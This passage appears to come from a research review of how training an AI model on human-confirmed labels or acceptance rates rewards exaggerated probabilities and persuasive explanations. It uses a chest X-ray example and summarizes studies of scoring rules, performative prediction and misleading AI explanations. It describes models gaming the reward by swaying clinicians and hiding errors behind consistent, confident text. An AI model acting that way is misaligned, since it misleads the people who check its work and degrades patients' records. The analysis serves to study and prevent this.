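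That net saving is only 0.009 out of 0.210, but an explanation can save much more. Suppose the text is so convincing that 95 per cent of clinicians record pneumonia, and the model states 95 per cent. The model's probability matches the share of clinicians who record pneumonia, the labels are nearly unanimous, and the penalty drops to 0.0475. Persuading nearly all of them that the lung is healthy would lower the penalty equally well. A proper scoring rule can thus reward an explanation for making verdicts predictable, whatever those verdicts are.

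The two kinds of influence also differ in how easily a developer would notice them. If the model gives a probability of 85 per cent and only 74.5 per cent of the confirmed labels are positive, a routine check of its probabilities will expose the exaggeration. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) examines how a company should design a predictor if it profits from readers' reactions but must keep the average gap between predictions and outcomes within a limit. When the profit depends only on the prediction shown, the best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in the middle, much like the X-ray model. A persuasive explanation can pass the routine check, because the confirmed labels match the model's probability of 95 per cent. Only blind labels or a later test would reveal the influence.

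### Why the honest report is not the best one

In the X-ray example, the label frequency is a weighted average of 70 per cent and the stated number. For any w below 1, it equals the stated number only when both are 70 per cent, so 70 per cent is the only fixed point. A model that reported 70 per cent would match both the blind and the confirmed labels, but it would not get the best score.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one that allows no ties with the honest report), outcomes can respond to forecasts in such a way that some other report scores better than the unique fixed point. If the response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, a best report other than 0 or 1 is almost never a fixed point. This happens because a small departure from an honest report adds very little to the penalty, while the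 resulting change in the labels can reduce it by more. In the X-ray example, when the model moves from 70 to 71 per cent, the gap adds about 0.00005 to the penalty, while the more one-sided labels remove about 0.0012. Developers who instead retrain repeatedly on the labels each version produces can end up at a fixed point, because each round takes those labels as given.

The same paper shows that, under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the best report differs from the label frequency by at most w times the report's distance from one half, and from the fixed point by at most w/(1 − w) times that distance. The X-ray example reaches both limits: the report of 85 per cent is 10.5 points above the label frequency of 74.5 per cent (0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105) and 15 points above the fixed point of 70 per cent (0.30/0.70 × 0.35 = 0.15). Since no report can be more than 0.5 from one half, the best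 report at this anchoring weight is never more than 15 points from the confirmed label frequency. These limits cover only the effect of the stated number, with the explanation held fixed.

A forecast over more possible findings can be wrong in more ways. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated linear responses. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities, treating each set of five as a point in space, was 0.10. They call this a toy setting, and nobody has measured whether clinicians' responses resemble the simulated ones.

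### Changing the scoring rule

For a yes-or-no question, a developer could in principle choose a scoring rule that makes the exaggeration as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such rules but doubt that they are practical, because the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. An expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars near two thirds but only a few cents near one half, and a model trained this way might predict poorly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule that keeps the exaggeration this small has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, as when a report must choose between pneumonia, heart failure and neither, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength.

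Fines are another option. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses the same blending formula as the X-ray example and adds an audit, with an average fine that grows as the report moves further from the original probability. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the forecaster still scores best by exaggerating somewhat, however large the fine, unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1. Larger fines only bring the best report closer to the original probability. Chan also considers people who react to extreme forecasts by moving toward even odds. The best report then errs in the opposite direction, so a developer who doesn't know how clinicians react can't just correct all the numbers downward.

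Chan is unsure how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm. With X-rays, a fairly natural way is to score some images against blind labels. If the developer does this for a random share s of the images, and the model can't tell which ones, the earlier formula still gives the best report, but with (1 − s)w in place of w. In the running example, using blind labels for one image in ten lowers the best report from 85 to about 82 per cent, and using them for half lowers it to about 74. Chan's fully honest scheme pays the forecaster a constant amount and relies on the audit alone. The equivalent for the X-ray model would be to score it only on blind labels.

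A forecast can be scored against someone who has read it without rewarding misreporting. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, 2023) describes a market for questions that nobody can settle. Most forecasters in it earn more the closer they are to the last forecaster, who has seen all the earlier reports. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by misreporting if the others are truthful and everyone expects this. This works because the last forecaster knows more than the others and makes proper use of their reports. A clinician who shifts 30 per cent of the way toward any number on the screen does not meet that condition, because she gives an exaggerated number the same weight as an honest one.

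Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, first try changing what is forecast. If a traffic forecast influences congestion only through the route that drivers choose, the forecaster can state the chance of a jam for each route separately, and those chances no longer depend on the forecast. This is hard to apply to confirmed labels, because the report directly influences the clinician's judgement, which is itself the label.

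Even when the outcomes no longer depend on the forecast, ordinary proper scoring rules can reward a false one. In one of their examples, an outcome has a 50 per cent chance under one action and a 25 per cent chance under another, and a decision-maker picks whichever action the forecaster gives the higher chance. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action 20 per cent steers the decision-maker to the second, where the outcome is easier to predict. This lowers the average quadratic penalty from 0.25 to about 0.19, and nobody observes the outcome of the first action, which would have exposed the lie.

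Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to remove the reward for predictability. Their score estimates only the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome frequency and leaves out the part that depends on how evenly the outcomes are split. This requires at least two outcomes per forecast, so the hospital would need two clinicians to read the same report and judge the image independently. In the X-ray example, the expected penalty would then be 0.011 for "85 per cent" and zero for "70 per cent", so the model would again do best by reporting honestly. A persuasive explanation that left every clinician certain of pneumonia, with a stated probability of 100 per cent, would also have a penalty of zero, so the score would neither reward nor discourage persuading them.

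## Which training procedures turn the reward into an incentive

If the anchoring weight is 0.30 and 70 per cent of blinded clinicians would find pneumonia, the X-ray model scores best by stating 85 per cent. Whether training ever moves its answer to 85 depends on how the developer updates the model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a model's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if training would teach the model that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" if the model behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

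A training procedure gives a model an incentive to persuade the person confirming the labels if its updates depend on how the model's outputs affect those labels. Fitting a model to labels, whether once or repeatedly, doesn't create this incentive. Training it to copy accepted reports, using reinforcement learning on acceptance, and choosing between model versions by their acceptance rates all can.

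### Fitting once to stored labels

Suppose an earlier version of the model gave a 90 per cent probability of pneumonia for a certain kind of image. This raised the share of those images labelled "pneumonia" from 70 per cent to 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 76 per cent. The developer now fits a new model to the labels the hospital stored. If the new model gives a probability r, its average quadratic penalty is 0.76(1 − r)² + 0.24r², because the stored labels stay the same whatever r is. The penalty is lowest when r is 76 per cent, and exaggerating beyond that increases it.

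The new model still inherits six points of error. If the earlier version had written explanations so convincing that 95 per cent of clinicians recorded pneumonia, the new model would learn to output 95 per cent, even if it wrote no explanations of its own. It would attribute the effect of the old explanations to the images.

### Refitting after every release

If the developer releases the 76 per cent model, collects new confirmed labels and refits the model, the inherited error shrinks. Each new report equals 0.49 plus 0.30 times the previous one, so 30 per cent of the distance from 70 per cent remains after each round.

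| Release | Probability stated | Confirmed labels that say "pneumonia" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 76% | 0.202 |
| 2 | 76% | 71.8% | 0.204 |
| 3 | 71.8% | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 70.2% | 0.209 |
| Limit | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |

Each refit fits the latest labels as well as possible, yet the penalty rises with each release. Even if the developer started by reporting 85 per cent, which scores best, clinicians would record pneumonia in 74.5 per cent of cases, and the next refit would lower the report to 74.5 per cent. Refitting never compares the labels that follow a report of 85 per cent with those that would have followed a report of 70 per cent.

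*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own release produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate is scored on the data its own release would produce. In the X-ray example, the stable report is 70 per cent and the optimal one is 85 per cent. The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast, and its formulas for the coin give the same two numbers when applied to the X-rays.

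*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. With the quadratic penalty and the blending formula, any w below 1 is weak enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, and refitting jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Clinicians who reliably contradicted the software would have the same effect. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its internal parameters, which fits this case because clinicians see only the predictions.

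Some of this research aims for the lowest loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimise the loss directly, accounting for the model's effect on the data. With confirmed labels, such an algorithm would teach the X-ray model to state 85 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues want honest forecasts, so they look for training methods that avoid the optimum. The methods they discuss hold the outcome frequencies fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, so refitting can only settle at fixed points. Gradient descent, which adjusts the forecast slightly after each outcome or batch of outcomes, also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. It computes how a different forecast would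 have scored against the outcome that occurred, treating that outcome as constant even if the forecast influenced it. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a "stop-gradient".

They obtain a similar result for methods that minimise regret, the shortfall against the best available forecaster. The result holds if that forecaster is scored on the outcomes that the model's forecasts produced. If the forecaster is instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced, low regret requires the performative optimum. In their model of a prediction market, equilibrium forecasts are close to fixed points when each trader has little weight.

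If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines where refitting ends. Under the earlier bank-run formula, refitting moves forecasts below 60 per cent toward 10 per cent and forecasts above 60 per cent toward 90 per cent.

When retraining reaches a fixed point, the model agrees with its confirmers, but both may be wrong. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses repeated refitting when the true answer stays the same and only people's labels change, as in medical diagnosis. If people who see the model's answers improve on them, the next model starts from a higher level. If they make the answers worse, quality falls with each release. A company that measures only agreement with its labels can't tell whether quality is rising or falling.

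Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people ten knapsack problems each, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants saw recommendations from models of varying quality. They improved on the recommendations at many quality levels, but sometimes submitted something worse, even though the two were fairly easy to compare. Financial incentives had no positive effect. Sühr and colleagues estimate from these answers that, if models were repeatedly refitted and each one perfectly reproduced the previous round's labels, the value of the solutions would level off at about 92 per cent of the maximum. This estimate is weak evidence about hospitals, because a diagnosis is usually harder to check than the value of a knapsack.

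### Copying the reports that clinicians accept

When a developer fits a model to labels, even a rejected report supplies a label for its image. The developer could instead keep only the accepted reports and train the model to write more like them. This is still ordinary supervised learning, but the model learns from the full text of reports that clinicians selected.

Suppose the model writes half its reports persuasively and half plainly, with equally accurate findings. Clinicians accept 85 per cent of the persuasive reports and 70 per cent of the plain ones. Out of 200 reports, they accept 85 persuasive and 70 plain ones, so a model that copies the accepted reports faithfully writes persuasively 55 per cent of the time. The ratio of persuasive to plain reports grows by a factor of 0.85/0.70, or 1.21, in each round. After ten rounds it is about seven to one, so 87 per cent of the reports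 are persuasive. The acceptance rate has risen from 77.5 to 83.1 per cent, but the findings are no more accurate.

Selecting which outputs to train on can act as a reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training on filtered outputs as supervised learning in which each output counts in proportion to its reward. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, this is the same as training the model to imitate only the accepted reports. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) analyses several training methods in the same terms and notes that the reward function in supervised fine-tuning "can be regarded as human selection".

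Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much the person likes an output. The next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The X-ray example works the same way, with the acceptance rate in place of e^r. Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty strength of 0.1, even if the developer never builds a reward model.

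The average of e^r keeps rising until all the remaining outputs are equally popular. In the limit, the model produces only the most popular of the outputs that the original model could already produce. In this idealised setting, copying can make a persuasive style dominant only if the original model could already produce it.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran experiments with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them based on a classifier's scores. When the chooser favoured images that the classifier scored as likely airplanes, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds. When it favoured images that were classified with high confidence, whatever their class, the classes became increasingly uneven because the classifier's confidence differed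 between them. Clinicians who mean to select for correctness could similarly end up selecting for a style.

Adding data from outside the loop limits the drift. When real images made up two thirds of the training mix, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. In the X-ray example, if half of each round's training reports came from the original even mix, the persuasive share would settle at about 55 per cent instead of climbing toward 100. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data wasn't enough protection when someone chose the outputs maliciously.

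Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models preferences that change along with the generator and identifies their drift as a further risk. Clinicians who mostly read persuasive reports might come to accept even fewer plain ones.

Language-model developers often use a reward model to select which outputs to train on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this "rejection sampling" and counts it among the most widely used methods for training on preferences, with Llama 2's chat models as one example. The method is appealing in the X-ray case because clinicians accept right findings more often than wrong ones, so the filter also removes many errors. But the model can carry a confident style over to any image, including difficult ones that it may lack the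 ability to read correctly.

### Reinforcement learning on acceptance

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different reports and each earns its own reward, so training compares them directly. Suppose the X-ray model currently states 80 per cent, and clinicians record pneumonia in 73 per cent of the cases where they read that figure. Refitting would lower the report to 73 per cent. With reinforcement learning on the same quadratic score, the model would also try nearby values. The average penalty falls from 0.205 at 75 per cent to 0.202 at 80 and 0.201 at 85, so training would raise the report.

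Oesterheld and colleagues trace this difference to what each method estimates. A policy gradient, a common reinforcement learning update, estimates how the average score changes with the forecast, including any effect the forecast has on the outcomes. Q-learning estimates a value for each possible forecast from the scores that followed it. Both methods therefore favour the performative optimum.

How quickly this happens depends on the size of the gain. Reporting 85 per cent instead of 80 lowers the average penalty by only 0.001 per report, while the penalty varies by about 0.3 from one label to the next. The difference in average penalty would reach twice its standard error only after about 650,000 reports at each value. The 15-point difference in acceptance between the persuasive and plain styles would reach that threshold after 60 reports in each style. Training on acceptance would probably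 change the model's wording long before training on the quadratic score produced this small exaggeration.

The incentive can also reach the language model through a reward model, even though the reward model is trained by supervised learning on stored verdicts. Because the reward model takes the report's text as input, it can learn that clinicians accept confident wording more often. When the language model tries different wordings, the reward model estimates how the verdict would change, so clinicians' past lapses can influence how the language model writes. If the reward model receives only the image and the finding, it can't reward wording.

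*Decoupled approval*, which Oesterheld and colleagues mention, can keep such an incentive hidden in reinforcement learning. The developer samples the action the model takes separately from the action the person judges, so an action earns no credit for swaying the judge. With X-rays, this would help only if the item the clinician judged, perhaps a bare finding, was not itself persuasive.

### Choosing between versions

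A developer could train several versions on stored labels, give each to some of the clinicians for a month, and keep the one with the highest acceptance rate. Suppose one version is right 82 per cent of the time, and clinicians accept 95 per cent of its right findings and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 85.1 per cent. Another is right only 80 per cent of the time but happens to write more convincingly, so clinicians accept 60 per cent of its wrong findings and the same 95 per cent of its right ones. Its acceptance rate is 88 per cent, so the developer keeps the less accurate version.

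A small trial might miss this difference, since each version would need about 1,100 X-rays for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Comparing the versions on a fixed set of stored labels would avoid the problem, because neither version could have influenced those labels.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether selecting among models can reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, it loses some accuracy now, but the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easier to predict. Models trained by gradient descent almost never made this trade. The researchers then trained populations of models and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth.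 Large populations often learned to make the trade, and more frequent replacement made this more common.

In another test, the model played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its current reward and raised the next one, but the basic training counted only the current reward. Without selection, models trained by policy gradient learned to defect, as intended. Large populations under selection often cooperated. In three of five Q-learning runs without selection, the model also kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because successive moves were usually the same and the current move got credit for the effect of the previous one.

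Krueger and colleagues' largest experiment simulated a news recommender. They programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it, and to use the service more if they liked its recommendations. Selecting among 20 models improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Selection caused this extra change only at accuracies above 60 per cent, and below that level it changed interests less than ordinary training did. The experiment shows that selection can amplify changes in readers' interests, but not that real readers respond as the simulated ones did.

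They also tried rotating the models through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one model's influence went to the next model in that copy. Rotation brought failures close to the level without selection in the two small tests, with some exceptions for small populations, but did not work well for the recommender. Rotating versions of the X-ray model among clinicians would probably not help either. In the small tests, a model's influence increases reward at a later step, but a persuasive report changes the verdict on that same report, so each version would keep the benefit of its own persuasion. For the same reason, training only on immediate reward would not hide the persuasion incentive.

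### When the conditions occur together

A training procedure turns the reward into an incentive to persuade the confirmer when four conditions hold. Outputs must vary, and the confirmer must give the label after seeing the output. The update must credit the output, or the version that produced it, for the label it received. The output must also have room for style, meaning that something other than the accuracy of its answers can vary and affect whether the confirmer accepts it. The table assumes that a person confirms the labels and that the reports include free text.

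| Procedure | Outputs vary | Labels follow exposure | Update credits the output for the label | Room for style | Acts on the persuasion incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to stored labels | Not in a way the update compares | Yes, to an earlier model's output | No | Yes, but the fit doesn't train the text | No |
| Repeated refitting | Between releases | Yes | No | Yes, but the fit doesn't train the text | No |
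| Copying accepted reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, by keeping accepted reports | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, live | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model | Yes | Yes, in the ratings behind the reward model | Yes, through an estimated verdict | Yes | Yes, if the reward model has learned the effect of style |
| Choosing by acceptance rate | Between versions | Yes | Yes, for each version as a whole | Yes | Yes |

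A fixed template for explanations would leave the model less room to persuade through style, though the model could still exaggerate its stated probability. Blind labels remove exposure altogether if the developer uses them at every stage. If a team trains on blind labels but then releases the version whose outputs clinicians accept most often, that choice can still favour persuasion.

None of the four conditions requires the model to intend anything. In the copying example, the model only imitates the reports it receives, and the share of persuasive reports grows because of which ones clinicians reject. A model can also be persuasive when training does not reward persuasion. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. A model trained once on reports by radiologists who write convincingly may write convincingly too, even when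 its finding is wrong.

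## Explanations and confident wording: their effect on acceptance of wrong answers

An explanation and confident wording in an X-ray report could each change how often a clinician accepts the finding. Researchers have tested both on people by keeping the answers the same and changing the text around them.

Training on acceptance would reward explanations that get more findings accepted, whether or not the findings are right. It would discourage explanations that help the clinician notice a wrong finding, because these lower the acceptance score even though they improve the hospital's records.

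### When the AI is no better than the reader

Many early studies found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than the people using it were. In one study, participants looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time unaided and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them defer more often, even if it teaches them nothing.

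Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beer or of books, were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument of at most two sentences for each option, including the wrong ones.

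On the beer reviews, people working alone had an accuracy of 0.82 and the AI had 0.84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 0.89, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's top answer gave 0.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation, including those a person had prepared, was significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

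The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the law-school questions when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Both effects would raise an acceptance score, even when they cancel out in a measure of accuracy. If an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 84 per cent of the time, a one-point rise in the acceptance rate for its right answers offsets a rise of about five points in the rate for its wrong ones. People's accuracy stays the same, but the share of answers they accept rises by 1.7 points. A developer who counts acceptances would therefore find that the explanation had helped, even though a researcher measuring accuracy would find no effect.

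The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the top answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could correctly classify the reviews that the AI got wrong, and may have learned to trust it less after seeing several obvious mistakes. When describing how they had worked, 30 per cent of the book participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer and 11 per cent for the law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

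If they are right, the protection may not carry over to confirmed labels. Their review participants learned after each item whether their answer was correct, and one stopped following the advice after it led to two errors. A clinician who confirms X-ray findings usually gets no such feedback, because her verdict becomes the stored answer. She would have to notice the model's mistakes on her own.

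Whether a confirmer can reject a model's mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers from a citizen-science project to judge whether blood was flowing or stalled in vessels of a mouse's brain. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. They therefore found it easier to reject the mistakes of an AI that raised too many false alarms about stalls, and their accuracy improved when they worked with it. The AI gave no explanations, so a confirmer's false acceptance rate can differ between two equally accurate models even when neither explains its answers.

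### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted words are a crude explanation compared with the fluent paragraphs that language models write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such paragraphs on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They could consult answers that the researchers had prepared with real language models and attributed to a fictional one called Theta. Half of these answers were wrong. Each came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

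With no explanation or links, participants accepted 67 per cent of the right answers and 78 per cent of the wrong ones. An explanation raised these figures to 78 and 83 per cent. Assuming independent responses, the increase for right answers is about three times its standard error, but the increase for wrong answers is only about one and a half times. On its own, this smaller increase would be weak evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

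Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Answers without explanations received 2.6 when right and 2.8 when wrong, while answers with explanations received 5.5 in both cases. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score explained answers highly but learn almost nothing about whether the answers were correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses and developers tune the models on human preferences.

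People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one that participants already believed. Discrimination was minus 11 points for bare answers, minus 5 for explained ones, and plus 5 for answers with links but no explanation. By the reasoning in *Rate or Fate?*, a model trained on acceptance gets worse when discrimination is negative and better when it is positive. Most questions don't mislead people this badly, but some X-rays might, if a patch that looks like pneumonia is usually something else.

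Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a larger effect on wrong answers. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool readers. People who saw only the claims were right 59 per cent of the time. Those who also read ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation were right 74 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78 per cent of the claims.

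When ChatGPT was right, people who read its explanations were right 87 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for people without help. When it was wrong, they accepted its verdict 65 per cent of the time, while unaided people gave the same wrong answer 51 per cent of the time. Part of this difference comes from seeing the verdict at all, and no group saw the verdict without the explanation. Each group had only 16 people, and results varied widely between them. Readers spent about as long on right explanations as on wrong ones. Many said that the text looked convincing, particularly when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

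In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The 1,192 participants rated how true a news headline or trivia statement seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's feedback and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

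A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases the reason added a little over 40 per cent to the verdict's effect. This comes close to measuring a persuasion incentive, because the verdict was equally wrong with and without the reason. However, the study measured changes in belief, not how many people would have pressed "accept".

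Danry and colleagues generated five candidate GPT-3 explanations for each verdict, ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition, checked the best ones and discarded some. Because of this selection, the effect was larger than an ordinary user of GPT-3 would have seen. It may be the more relevant number for a model trained on acceptance, since such training also keeps the versions that work best.

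They also report that explanations for wrong verdicts moved beliefs further than explanations for right ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. But they measured how far each person's rating moved from first to second. If most people's first ratings were already close to the truth, explanations for right verdicts could not move them as far.

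Danry and colleagues found no evidence that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at resisting wrong explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a wrong explanation. Trust in AI made people more responsive to verdicts given without explanations, but it did not increase the additional effect of explanations.

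Language models now write far better than GPT-3 and can also answer a reader's objections. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which examines such conversations, cites evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying large amounts of relevant information. It raises the possibility that this works about equally well for accurate and inaccurate beliefs. Reading a single report differs from arguing with a chatbot, but a report could also persuade a confirmer by listing many supporting details.

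Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, cite an experiment in which explanations that conveyed no useful information won about as much trust as real ones. If clinicians reacted the same way, an X-ray model could get more of its findings accepted by adding a sentence such as "this finding is based on the features of the image".

### Which formats would an acceptance score favour?

The table applies the acceptance rates from Kim and colleagues and Si and colleagues to a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, to compare an acceptance score with the accuracy of the labels people give. The last two columns show the change in percentage points. Where people saw no verdict, "accepted" means their own answer happened to match ChatGPT's.

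| Change in what people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: explanation added to a bare answer | 67% to 78% | 78% to 83% | +10 | +8 |
| Kim and colleagues: links added to a bare answer | 67% to 73% | 78% to 68% | +3 | +7 |
| Kim and colleagues: links added to an explained answer | 78% to 80% | 83% to 77% | 0 | +3 |
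| Si and colleagues: explained verdict added to a bare claim | 61% to 87% | 51% to 65% | +24 | +18 |
| Si and colleagues: explained verdict added to Wikipedia passages | 79% to 87% | 46% to 57% | +9 | +4 |
| Si and colleagues: arguments for both sides in place of one explained verdict | 87% to 73% | 65% to 44% | −15 | −7 |

Explanations raised both acceptance rates in both studies. Links raised the true rate and lowered the false one. Arguments for both sides lowered both.

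For this fairly accurate model, the score and the quality of the labels never move in opposite directions. Four out of five answers are right, so any change that gets more of them accepted improves the labels, even if a few more wrong answers are accepted too. But the change in the score is a poor measure of how much the labels improve. Explanations and links improve the labels by similar amounts, yet explanations raise the score about three times as much as links do.

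If the model is right only half the time, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a bare answer raises the acceptance score by 8 points and the share of correct labels by 3. Adding links lowers the score by 2 points but raises the share of correct labels by 8, so explanations score higher even though links produce more correct labels. A model would lose reward by giving people links to check its answers if it were right less than about 62 per cent of the time.

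An X-ray model with high average accuracy can be that unreliable on faint patches. If training lets it vary the format from case to case, it would get the most reward by pointing to checkable evidence on clear images and writing a smooth paragraph on unclear ones. The clinician would then get less help with checking the unclear images, where she needs it most. These acceptance rates come from trivia questions and non-specialist readers, so they shouldn't be applied to a hospital, though the same calculation would work with a hospital's own rates.

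### When an explanation makes checking cheap

An explanation can lower the false acceptance rate if it makes errors easier to find. Si and colleagues, citing work by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Fok and Weld, treat helping people verify predictions as one purpose of explanations. Danry and colleagues cite the Vasconcelos study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), as evidence that honest explanations can make people depend less on an AI.

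The earlier model by Yin and colleagues, in which a paid worker's effort is proportional to the AI's error rate, helps explain why studies disagree. If an explanation makes checking half as hard, the worker should put in twice as much effort. But effort depends on the error rate the worker perceives, so if the same explanation also makes errors seem only a quarter as common, effort falls to half its level without the explanation. Explanations may therefore reduce acceptance of wrong answers in tasks where they make checking much easier, and increase it where they mainly reassure the worker.

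In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations for law-school questions took a lot of effort to check, because participants had to work through the logic of the whole question to test an argument for one option. Only 2 per cent of participants on that task described using the explanations to validate the AI's reasoning, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this effort was the reason.

Links let readers check an answer. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When the answer was wrong and came without an explanation, links increased the average time spent on a question from 0.9 to 1.4 minutes, and acceptance fell by 10 points. But participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. A model rewarded for acceptance could exploit this by citing pages that look respectable but don't support its answer, because most readers would not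 find out.

Contradictions within an explanation are even easier to spot. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This result rests on only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed.

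Si and colleagues saw the same behaviour. When readers correctly overruled ChatGPT, about 41 per cent of the reasons they gave were that it had contradicted itself. Danry and colleagues found that people were less inclined to believe a false headline when the reason given for it would not have proved the verdict even if true. They found no clear effect of this kind for true headlines.

Readers can catch these errors because the explanations are flawed. Training on acceptance would favour wrong answers with consistent explanations over wrong answers with contradictory ones. A model can probably learn to avoid contradictions more easily than it can learn to read a difficult X-ray, so the warning signs could disappear faster than the errors. The false acceptance rate would then rise even if clinicians remained just as careful.

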